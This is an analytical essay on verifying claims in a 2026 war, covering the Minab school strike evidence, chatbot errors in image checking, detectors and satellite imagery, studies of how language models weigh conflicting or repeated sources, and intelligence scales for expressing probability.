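Iran was right that the building was a school, though boys studied there as well as girls. Iran's claim about who attacked it was weaker evidence, since Iran would probably have blamed the United States and Israel for any explosion that morning. Rubio's statement was compatible with an American strike, because a military can hit a school without meaning to.

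Journalists first established the location by matching videos of the ruins to older pictures of the school. Members of the EBU network also used satellite images and Farsi signs on two nearby Guard buildings.

Evidence about the weapon took another week to appear. OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) describes a seven-second clip from Mehr, an Iranian state news agency. The clip shows a missile hitting a building in the compound, probably a clinic, while smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. Frankel, writing for the Associated Press, reports that the AP matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles in the clip to satellite pictures. Mehr had an obvious interest in publishing the video, but the match did not depend on Mehr's honesty.

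Trevor Ball of the investigative group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have in this war. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, said only that it was consistent with a Tomahawk, because the clip was of poor quality. The video doesn't show the strike on the school itself, so neither identification covers that strike.

Later work narrowed that gap. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used the sun's position to time several new videos and concluded that the attackers probably hit the school in the first of two waves. One video, filmed from just over 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles landing in the area. In July, the London research group Forensic Architecture published a reconstruction that puts nine strikes in the first minute and a half and has the school as the fourth building hit.

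This sequence is also strong evidence against the main rival explanation, a misfired Iranian missile. A single stray missile might hit a school, but it would not hit building after building in the same compound. Supporters of the misfire theory had shared a photograph as proof, but it came from Zanjan, a city in another part of Iran. New Lines Magazine also investigated the theory and rejected it. Some details were hard to establish even with so much footage. Minab's mayor said the school was hit three times, while later investigations found two strikes.

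By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had reached the same conclusion about responsibility. Officials and others familiar with it told The New York Times (2026) that the strike was a targeting mistake and that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, citing an unnamed official, that a formal investigation followed. These sources were anonymous, but their account contradicted their own president and damaged their own institution.

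The official account then stalled. According to a CNN report carried by the Californian station KEYT, investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official explained the later delay by saying that the failures went back years. In July an official told AP (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections. On 9 November, six days after the vote, the Pentagon still described its investigation as ongoing.

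A UN fact-finding mission reported on 18 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike. It also found that the school was the "intended point of impact". This is compatible with the American inquiry's "targeting mistake", because officers can aim precisely at a building while being wrong about what it is. Satellite pictures showed small round holes in several roofs in the compound, which is good evidence of precise aim. Investigators need documents and witnesses to establish what the officers believed about the building and whether they were reckless, because pictures can't show either.

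### The photograph of the graves

Araghchi also posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. An Indian lawyer with a large following wrote that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, and his post drew more than 600,000 views.

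Many people asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* reports that Grok placed the graves in Jakarta, but at other times explained the same images differently. Other AI models, including Google's Gemini, also attributed the photograph to a different disaster. Grok's answer did little to confirm the lawyer's claim that the graves were in Indonesia, since Grok draws on posts on X and the lawyer may have asked a chatbot himself.

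Alt News found the photograph on Reuters's website, dated 2 March, and then compared another picture of the burial site with Google Maps. The layout matched Minab's cemetery. The map comparison was the stronger evidence because Reuters had credited the photograph to an Iranian government source, so Reuters was not an independent source for it.

The photograph was authentic and came from the right place and time, but the caption was inaccurate. Araghchi wrote that the graves were for more than 160 girls. The later official toll listed 120 pupils, and more of them were boys than girls. An assistant should have confirmed the picture, corrected the number, and added that rows of graves can't show who fired the missile.

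Grok also misattributed videos of the ruined school to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. In another case, some users attributed a genuine image published by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE to a 2021 attack in Kabul. Grok kept describing the image as old for hours, and called the media reports a hoax.

### Chatbots as image checkers

The best count of such errors comes from the previous war. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025. About 130,000 concerned the conflict, and nearly half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. These posts show what people asked about, but the error rate comes only from the 312 replies Grok gave about a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport.

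Before X attached a community note (a correction written by users) to the video, 31% of Grok's replies said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure rises to 34% with replies that confirmed the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute. If each reply independently had a 31% chance of affirming the claim, a user who asked twice would have received one affirmation and one other answer about 43% of the time. Asking again is therefore an easy way to expose an unreliable answer, but two matching answers don't prove much, because about one pair in ten would have affirmed the false claim.

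Once the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, and its accuracy improved. This suggests that Grok did better when it could look up someone else's check than when it had to judge the footage itself. Such checks are least available in the first hour, when users need them most. DFRLab also found a case in which access to news led to a wrong answer. Grok treated accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CNN and other outlets as evidence that an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings was real, although the reports showed only that strikes were happening.

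Grok did better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

For the 2026 war there are examples but no error rate. The ASL19 review doesn't state how many replies it covered, and it selected failures, so nobody can calculate from it how often Grok was wrong. The Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh published the same text, which makes the two publications one study. Its examples are still useful because they show how many different things can go wrong:

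| Type of error | Example from the review |
|---|---|
| Real picture, wrong place or date | Videos of the Minab school attributed to Peshawar in 2014 |
| Fake accepted as real | An AI-generated rain of missiles on Tel Aviv |
| Old footage accepted as new | An Israeli strike in Gaza described as recent footage from Tehran |
| Misread text | "In memory of Epstein Island victims" reported as "Death to Israel" |
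| Answer changes with the language | The Tel Aviv video was real in English and came from Gaza in Arabic |

The review lists the lack of sound at the moment of impact as one sign that the Tel Aviv video was fake. That is a bad test by itself, because a genuine video filmed from a few kilometres away would also be silent at that moment. The uniform pattern of the falling missiles is better evidence.

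Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the question's wording. He recommends asking it to describe only what is visible, read any text and list what is too blurred to identify. Asking "Is this real?" pushes the model to guess beyond the image. His advice is plausible, but the review didn't test whether these prompts reduce errors.

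A second review, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, is more encouraging about retrieval. Grok's mentions of Factnameh rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day, and reached 560 by 8 April, in 17 languages. These citation counts don't show whether the answers were right, and Factnameh is ASL19's own project, so ASL19 has an interest in the result. The same review cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. An assistant may therefore miss a correction that a human could open in seconds.

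Other chatbots have the same problems as Grok. In June 2025 NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* tested some of them on images linked to the war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from the conflict, then attributed it to the wrong military operation. Claude said that it couldn't authenticate the material, which was less informative but didn't add a false origin. Full Fact's longer trial of several chatbots found 39 major errors in five months, some of them about images.

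A false claim about a photograph's origin can be very specific. DW reported that when users asked Grok about a 2025 photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza, it said the photograph showed a Yazidi girl near Mount Sinjar in Iraq on 10 August 2014. An assistant should accept an exact date only if it can open the older copy of the image, even though such a date looks like the result of a search.

Language models are more useful for suggesting where to look. Full Fact's *From London to Java* cites Bellingcat tests which found that AI tools can support geolocation but still give confidently worded wrong answers. When Full Fact tried ChatGPT, its coordinates led the team to a street view of a school in Indonesia, but the school matched a different clip in the same compilation, not the video they were investigating. A suggested location is an unverified claim until somebody compares it with a map.

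### Detectors, watermarks and content credentials

AI detectors estimate whether an image is AI-generated. One called ImageWhisperer rated DW's altered satellite picture as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence, but DW warned that such tools produce false positives. That score means a 73% chance that the picture is AI-generated only if the program is well calibrated.

The chance that a flagged picture is fake depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common fakes are among the pictures it checks. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine pictures. If half of the pictures are fake, 90% of the flagged ones are fake. If only one picture in ten is fake, only half of the flagged ones are. A far larger share of flags will therefore be false alarms when an assistant checks photographs from an established agency than when it checks anonymous viral posts.

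Google's image generators add an invisible watermark called SynthID. Fact-checkers used its detector to show that Google's AI had made an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which the Iranian embassy in Austria had published after the Minab strike. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it's real, because other companies' generators don't necessarily add SynthID. If a picture has a 50% chance of being fake and a quarter of fakes carry the watermark, a negative result lowers the chance only to 43%.

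Content credentials are cryptographically signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, showing where it came from and how it was changed. A valid record can show that the file hasn't been altered since it was signed, but not that its caption is true. A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen. Alimardani and Rigot want companies to add credentials by default when an image or video is captured, and platforms to preserve them on upload. They also want the records to distinguish ordinary AI editing from fabrication, because many real photographs now include some ordinary AI editing.

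Missing credentials should not count against a witness, who may have good reason to hide. During the Iranian crackdown of January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of protests. Contacts in Shiraz sent photographs of blood on a pavement that showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher was dangerous. Such a picture has no skyline to help geolocate it and may have no metadata. Alimardani and Rigot mention apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses control the identifying data attached to a recording. An assistant should describe a picture like this as unverified and not treat the lack of detail as a sign of forgery.

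### The limits of satellite pictures

Satellites can photograph places that journalists can't reach, and the local government can't confiscate the images. In the first days after the Minab strike, satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around the school while outside media still couldn't verify other details. But a satellite passes only at particular times, so two images show only that the damage happened sometime between them. Clouds can hide the site, and small fragments or people may not be visible.

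The supply of satellite images also depends on companies and governments. Vantor, a commercial operator, released pictures from 2 March showing damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and at a Saudi refinery. But a company can delay or withhold pictures, and American licensing rules allow the government to restrict what its companies collect and sell. If an assistant finds no recent satellite picture of a site, it can't conclude that the site is undamaged. It should first check whether anyone has published a picture taken after the reported strike.

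Satellite images can also be faked. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared "before and after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar in a post that had more than 950,000 views. DW found that the destruction was fake. An assistant should look for the name of the satellite company and the date of capture, then for a picture of the same place from another supplier. If a screenshot has neither a company name nor a date, the assistant should treat it more like an anonymous post than a measurement.

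### Accepting fakes and rejecting real evidence

Image checkers can accept fakes or reject real pictures, and a rule that reduces one error often increases the other. A chatbot that called every picture fake would never accept a forgery, but it would dismiss every genuine photograph of a massacre. It would still score 80% on a test in which 80 of 100 pictures were fake, so a single accuracy figure can hide these errors. A useful test would report the share of fakes accepted and the share of real pictures rejected, and count "can't tell" answers separately. DFRLab's 31% covers only the share of fakes accepted, for one video.

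The errors also reinforce each other. When people learn that a widely shared image was fake, they have more reason to doubt the next one, even if it is real. As fakes improve, people with something to hide can more easily dismiss real evidence as fabricated, an advantage that researchers in 2018 named the "liar's dividend". They don't have to prove the accusation. A few hours of doubt may be enough, because many people will have stopped following the story by the time a fact-checker confirms where the image was taken.

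Both errors occurred after the Minab strike. The funeral scene and the embassy's schoolbag were fakes about a real attack, and many people rejected the real photograph of the graves. Alimardani and Rigot describe a similar sequence in April, when a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets as evidence of Iran's January massacres. Once fact-checkers exposed the picture, the Iranian authorities could cite it to discredit genuine records of the killings.

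A fake picture is good evidence about the account that posted it but usually weak evidence about the event, because people fake pictures of real attacks as well as invented ones. Suppose fakes appear after 60% of real attacks and 80% of invented ones. Discovering a fake would lower a 90% probability that the attack happened only to 87%. An assistant that finds the schoolbag picture is fake should stop using it as evidence and trust the embassy less. It should barely change its estimate that a missile hit the school, which rests on other pictures.

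## How language models weigh sources that disagree

Grading sources, tracing copies and checking pictures only help if the results change the assistant's answer. Four controlled studies from 2026 tested whether language models adjust their answers in this way. In each, researchers gave models conflicting information, changed one feature of it, such as a source's record or the number of times a claim appeared, and measured how much the answers changed. They used constructed cases because they could not repeat a real event with only one feature changed.

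### Knowing which source is better

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 fictional cases. In a typical case, one observer reports that an office binder is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower one. The case also shows that one observer was right in seven of their last eight reports and the other in four. A second version swaps the two records and changes nothing else. In both versions, the model has to say which location the evidence supports better.

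The "history swap" measures how much the exchange matters. It is the share of cases in which a model picks the second observer's answer when that observer has the better record, minus the share when that observer has the worse one. A score of 100 points means that the model always followed the better record, and 0 means that exchanging the records made no difference overall. In separate requests, each model also had to name the observer with the better record. These are the results for six models on the 300 most closely matched cases:

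| Model | Named the better source | History swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

All six models could tell which source was better, but the effect on their answers ranged from complete reversal to no change. An assistant may therefore correctly explain which of two ministries has the better record, yet ignore that record when deciding which to believe.

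A model can score low without making a mistake. With two possible answers, a report from an observer who is right half the time adds no information, while a report from one who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7. If nothing else favours either cabinet, exchanging the observers' records should always reverse the answer, as it did for GPT-6 Sol. But each case also includes a trusted record of where the binder was earlier that day, and in this test the two later reports only partly identify the binder. A model that put the odds that the binder hadn't moved above 7 to 1 could reasonably give the same answer both times. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these questions, so the scores measure how sensitive a model is to a source's record, not how often the model was right.

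The models also recognized equally reliable sources less consistently than the first column suggests. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-6 Sol said they were equal 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 32%, and GPT-5.4 4%. If a user asks which of two equally good sources is more reliable, a model may well pick one instead of saying they are equal.

The order of the statements also affected some models' choices. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 44 points towards whichever statement came last, although the stated times of the events had not changed. The shift was 14 points for GPT-5.4 and under 6 for the other three commercial models in the table (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7). This matters because an assistant reads documents in the order a search engine returns them.

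### Making a source's record count

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change the weighting by inserting text just before the question. They did this with three Qwen models, none of which had paid much attention to the records, and measured the history swap again on all 500 cases:

| Inserted text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
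| The relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts as a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The structured record plus a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the rule, the models had to consider each source's record, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent and when the events happened. They were not to treat repeated reports from the same evidence as independent corroboration, or to decide by the order of the text alone.

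Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and arranging them neatly added little. The rule made the biggest difference, partly because the models had been told to consider the records and did so. Without correct answers to compare against, there is no way to tell whether their judgements improved. The models still answered every question correctly when the case included a trusted record that settled it.

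The changes had side effects. Restating the facts made both larger models less responsive to whether two reports rested on separate evidence. This effect fell from 59 to 45 points in one model and from 29 to 15 in the other. Adding the rule raised it above its starting level. The smallest model never responded to the sources' records, but the rule made it much more responsive to independent evidence. A developer who adds such a rule therefore needs to test for side effects in the model the assistant will use.

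The remedy is also harder to apply during a crisis than in the laboratory, where a program copied the relevant facts from cases whose structure the researchers already knew. In a crisis, the assistant has to work out for itself who copied whom and how often each source has been right, so even a neat record of its findings could contain several mistakes.

### Noticing a false number and using it anyway

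A source can also look more reliable than it is. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect impossible statistics in a report. They gave models a workplace chat in which four sources reported different figures for the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The models then had to give one estimate.

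Suppose three sources put customer retention between 80% and 85%, and an analyst puts it at 49%. In some versions the analyst gives only the number. In others the analyst describes a sensible study of 2,400 accounts, with no statistics, with a believable 95% interval of 46–52%, or with an interval of 48.97–49.03%. The last interval is impossible because a sample of 2,400 gives a margin of about two percentage points either way, and a margin of 0.03 points would take roughly ten million accounts. Another version replaces the study with technical jargon that doesn't fit the question.

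The researchers scored each answer by how far it moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst's number. A score of 0 means the model gave that average, and 1 means it gave the analyst's number. In this example, an estimate of 60% would score 0.67.

When the six models saw the analyst's claim alone and were asked for a statistical review, they identified the faulty interval in 95–100% of cases. In the chat, the same interval shifted their estimates nearly as much as a valid one. Across all models and topics, when the analyst was the only dissenter, impossible statistics produced about 74% of the extra shift that valid statistics did. The mismatched jargon had little effect, so the models distinguished a suitable method from an unsuitable one, but they mostly failed to check whether the numbers were compatible with the method.

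However, the models sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. In the advertising case, the analyst reported a p-value that was a tenth of the smallest value possible in an experiment with 14 regions. Even when this error was presented in isolation, the models spotted it at most 23% of the time. All six models also criticised every valid claim under the review prompt, so users learn little from a model's objections unless the model names the specific flaw.

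Doubts in a model's written reasoning may not affect its answer. The researchers could read this reasoning for five of the models. In the retention case, these models questioned the impossible interval 12–29% of the time. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48–77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval "suspicious" and "unrealistically precise", then estimated 52–55%, close to the analyst's 49%. In the port explosion, a model would make a similar error if it trusted a death toll of "246 to 248" more because it is precise, when it came from interviews with forty frightened residents.

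To look for the reason, Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers to detect from the internal activity of two open models whether a statistic was valid or impossible. When the claim stood alone, the classifiers' average scores were 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The information seems to get lost when the model combines sources, although it could have survived in a more complicated form that the classifiers missed.

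They then tried warnings. A general request to think critically had no meaningful effect. A second prompt told the models to verify that each source's statistics were internally consistent, and a third named the exact checks that would expose the flaws. The table shows the score for impossible statistics first and for valid ones second:

| Model | No warning | Told to verify | Given the exact checks |
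|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the warnings produced blanket scepticism, because every model whose reliance on impossible statistics fell also relied less on valid ones. That describes Sonnet well under the second prompt, but it overstates the problem for some of the other models. Telling Opus to verify cut its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05, which seems worthwhile. With the exact checks, the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. However, those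 checks require knowing in advance what is wrong, and they made Qwen and OLMo rely more on both kinds of statistics.

These findings all come from chats with one fixed structure and four sources. Models might do better or worse with thirty documents of uneven length, which is closer to what a search returns.

### When evidence meets a first answer

A model usually leans towards an answer before it reads any source. If asked what caused an explosion in a wartime port, for example, it may already lean towards a missile. Kawada and Kellis measured how such leanings combine with outside evidence, in more than ten million trials with 12 open models. They recorded the probability a model gave each possible answer, then showed it one answer as a tool's output or a user's remark, and checked whether it adopted that answer. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and several sciences, so the researchers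 always knew the correct answer.

Their formula, written for the odds between the answer shown and a rival, is:

> final odds = (initial odds)^w × push from the evidence

Here *w* is the weight the model gives to its first opinion. Bayes' rule requires *w* to be 1, but in the arithmetic tests it was always well below that.

Underweighting a model's initial estimate does the most damage when a claim is far-fetched. Suppose a model initially assigns an accident twice the probability of a missile and sixty times that of an earthquake, then reads a report that warrants a likelihood ratio of 4. If the report supports a missile, Bayes' rule makes a missile twice as likely as an accident, while a model that gives its initial estimate a weight of 0.4 makes it three times as likely. If the report supports an earthquake, Bayes' rule puts the odds of an earthquake against an accident at 1 to 15, while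 the same model puts them at about 4 to 5.

Gemma-4-31B was most easily persuaded by claims it already found plausible. When a source suggested the model's own most common wrong answer, the model adopted it 65% of the time, compared with only 6% for comparable wrong answers. A source's overall error rate therefore can't predict how much harm it will do. In wartime, a false report of a missile may be more likely to mislead an assistant than a false report of a gas leak, because the assistant would have guessed a missile anyway.

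The way a claim's source was labeled also affected how much weight the models gave it. A user who wrote "my calculator showed" a number persuaded the nine models tested on arithmetic more often than one who wrote "I believe the answer is" the same number. The median difference was about 18 percentage points, though anyone can type either phrase. The models also gave their own first opinion less weight when the answer arrived as tool output. Search results usually reach an assistant as tool output, so a stranger's post may gain some authority just by passing through a search tool.

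The results were starkest on the logic problems. When asked to check proposed solutions that broke the rules, and allowed to work through them, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90%. But when the same solutions were presented as outside evidence, the models adopted 93–100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B had rejected all of the solutions when checking them, and it adopted all of them as evidence. Together with the results on source records and impossible statistics, this is strong evidence that a model can check a claim correctly in one step and still give a wrong answer in the next.

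Writing more before answering might help. In the science problems, most models wrote very little before answering, even when they had room for thousands of words. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted wrong answers in 45% of the trials where it wrote least and 21% of those where it wrote most, compared with 93% when it had to answer tersely. But this was one model, and Pradhan and Goley found the problem they reported in models that reasoned before answering.

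The formula describes well how models adopt the suggested answer, but it doesn't account for how evidence for one answer also changed the odds between others. It also comes from problems with exact solutions, whereas people may never all agree on what caused last night's explosion.

Misleading context can make a model answer incorrectly even when it seems to know a fact perfectly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 34%. In their main tests, a single misleading voice lowered a Qwen3 model's accuracy by about 18% on questions where it knew the surrounding facts best and by 29% where it knew them least. During a crisis a model knows hardly any surrounding facts, so its first answer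 should be particularly easy to change, and asking the same question repeatedly won't reveal this.

### Official voices and repeated claims

A government will often be the source that dislodges it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how much the type of source matters by giving 13 open models 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attached invented sources to the tables and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They presented every pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option could not distort the result.

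The models broadly ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, including both named people and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, most answers matched these preferences, but a significant preference reversed in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model's answers about credibility are therefore an imperfect guide to which source it will follow.

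Repetition was enough to overturn this ranking. When a government source and a social media user disagreed, showing the user's table twice moved the models an average of 30 percentage points towards the user, and all 13 then preferred the user's version. Showing identical tables from two different users moved them 34 points. But naming both users above a single table moved them only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. They were responding mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

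Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Nine of the 13 models also gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability below 13%, even though the two versions were equally plausible and a source's name was the only basis for choosing between them.

Newer models don't all behave this way. Zhang and colleagues started with a single report of a piece of evidence and changed it in three steps. First the same messenger repeated it, then a second messenger passed on the same evidence, and finally the second messenger brought separate evidence. The table shows how many points each step added to the share of cases in which the model accepted the claim:

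| Model | Same messenger repeats it | Second messenger, same evidence | Second messenger, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |

A model that reasoned correctly would score 0 in the first two columns, because copies add no evidence, and well above 0 in the last. GPT-5.4 came closest, although it had almost ignored the sources' records. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the two kinds of copy combined as much weight as the separate evidence. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite mistake and believed a report less when it was repeated, which repetition alone doesn't justify.

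Kawada and Kellis found that most of their models also largely discounted an exact repeat. The studies seem to contradict each other, and the age of the models can explain only part of the difference. Schuster and colleagues used models released in 2024 and early 2025, but Kawada and Kellis also tested two of these, both from the Llama 3.1 family. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

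In Schuster's test, the model had to choose between two equally plausible values. A small influence can decide such a choice, particularly when the original preference is weak. Gemma-3-4B, for example, favoured the government over social media by only 3 points. Kawada and Kellis repeated a tool's message without including a competing source. Zhang's cases stated which evidence each messenger was passing on, so the models didn't have to detect the copying. Real reprints seldom state this. Metales and colleagues used real articles, and repeated false claims still misled the model phi4 until software removed the copies. It would be unsafe to assume that GPT-5.4's good result carries over to twenty unmarked articles based on one press release.

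### A training fix and its cost

Instructions had not been enough, so Schuster and colleagues tried training. They kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B as a teacher and trained a second copy on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The training rewarded the second copy for answering the repeated version as the teacher had answered the unrepeated one. A smaller part of the reward kept its other answers close to the teacher's. The training examples named only newspapers and individual people, while the final test used governments and social media accounts to check whether the effect of training extended to other types of source.

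Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 46 points to under 10, when a government's claim conflicted with an unattributed one. When a government's claim conflicted with a social media user's, the effect fell by 78%, from 33 points to 7.

In the process, the model lost part of its preference for attributed information. Its preference for a government claim over an unattributed one fell from 30 points to 21.5, a drop of more than a quarter. Its preference for governments over social media rose from 3 points to 9. The researchers count both results as success at preserving the original ranking, but whether a stronger preference for governments is desirable depends on the claim.

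A deeper limitation is that the method teaches a model to keep its original preferences whether or not they were right, so if the teacher gave ministries too much weight, the trained model would too. After training, the model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table. This is sensible if the second user copied the first, but it could discard real corroboration if both saw the fire themselves. The model had no way to tell these situations apart in any of the tests.

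The fix also remains untested on larger models and ordinary prose. The researchers acknowledge that removing exact copies before the model reads them would work as well. Their training would be more useful where duplicates are hard to spot.

### Errors and defensible habits in a crisis

In the port example, the defence ministry says that debris from a drone caused a small fire, twelve outlets repeat the claim, and one ship's captain reports that three tanks are burning. The ministry's version has an official label, appears thirteen times, reaches the assistant as search output, and may match what the model would have guessed. Each of these features made a claim more persuasive in at least one study. None of the studies combined all four, so nobody knows whether their effects add up, but each would favour the ministry's claim over the captain's. Repetition can also favour a false rumour about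 a missile over the ministry's account, if hundreds of posts spread the rumour while the ministry speaks once.

Some of these habits would be wrong in any setting, while others depend on the claim:

| Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Believing a claim more because the text repeats it | An error, unless the repeats rest on separate observations |
| Changing the answer when only the order of the documents changes | An error |
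| Giving a report extra credit for impossible statistics | An error, since they should lower trust in the report |
| Adopting an answer after correctly rejecting it | An error |
| Ignoring a source's record | Usually an error, but stronger evidence can outweigh a record |
| Ranking governments above individuals | Defensible for some claims, with nothing else to go on |
| Giving a first opinion too little weight | An error in arithmetic, often sensible with breaking news |
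| Trusting valid statistics less after a warning | A cost that may be worth paying |

The preference for governments is the hardest to judge. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalised people sometimes know better. Their models had to decide on facts such as dates of birth, for which a civil registry should outrank an anonymous account. In a war, the right default depends on the type of claim. An assistant that applies one ranking to every claim will therefore look sensible in most tests but fail when an official has the strongest reason to mislead.

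Discounting a model's initial opinion is easier to defend during a crisis than in arithmetic, because the opinion comes from training data that ended before the event and may reflect little more than what usually happens in such places. If the model is overconfident in that opinion, giving it less weight corrects the error. But the same habit makes it easy for the first search result to replace the opinion. A model that rightly considers an earthquake very unlikely should need more than one post reporting it before treating it as 50% likely.

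Tests that force a model to choose between sources may also make some of these habits look worse than they would be in use, where an assistant can write "the ministry and the captain disagree, and no independent picture has settled it." But most of the models in Schuster's study rarely declined to choose, even when that was one of the listed answers.

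## Putting uncertainty into words and numbers

After weighing its sources, an assistant has to tell the user how sure it is, and the usual words for this can mislead even the people who choose them. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

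Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings. Their first attempt attached odds to 11 phrases, which drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. For the second, they started from the numbers and set five bands between impossibility and certainty. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others objected that it gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt it as a fixed vocabulary.

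He wanted to reserve the word "possible", with no "just" or "distinctly" in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Using it would then be a way of declining to give an estimate. But readers supply a number anyway. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found people using and interpreting "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An assistant that can't estimate the odds should therefore say so in a full sentence.

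Kent was just as wary of "reportedly", which by itself doesn't indicate whether the report is reliable. In a crisis the word applies to almost every claim, so an assistant needs to name the person or organisation that reported it.

### The American and British scales

ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires US analysts to use one of two sets of seven terms. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

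| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
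| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
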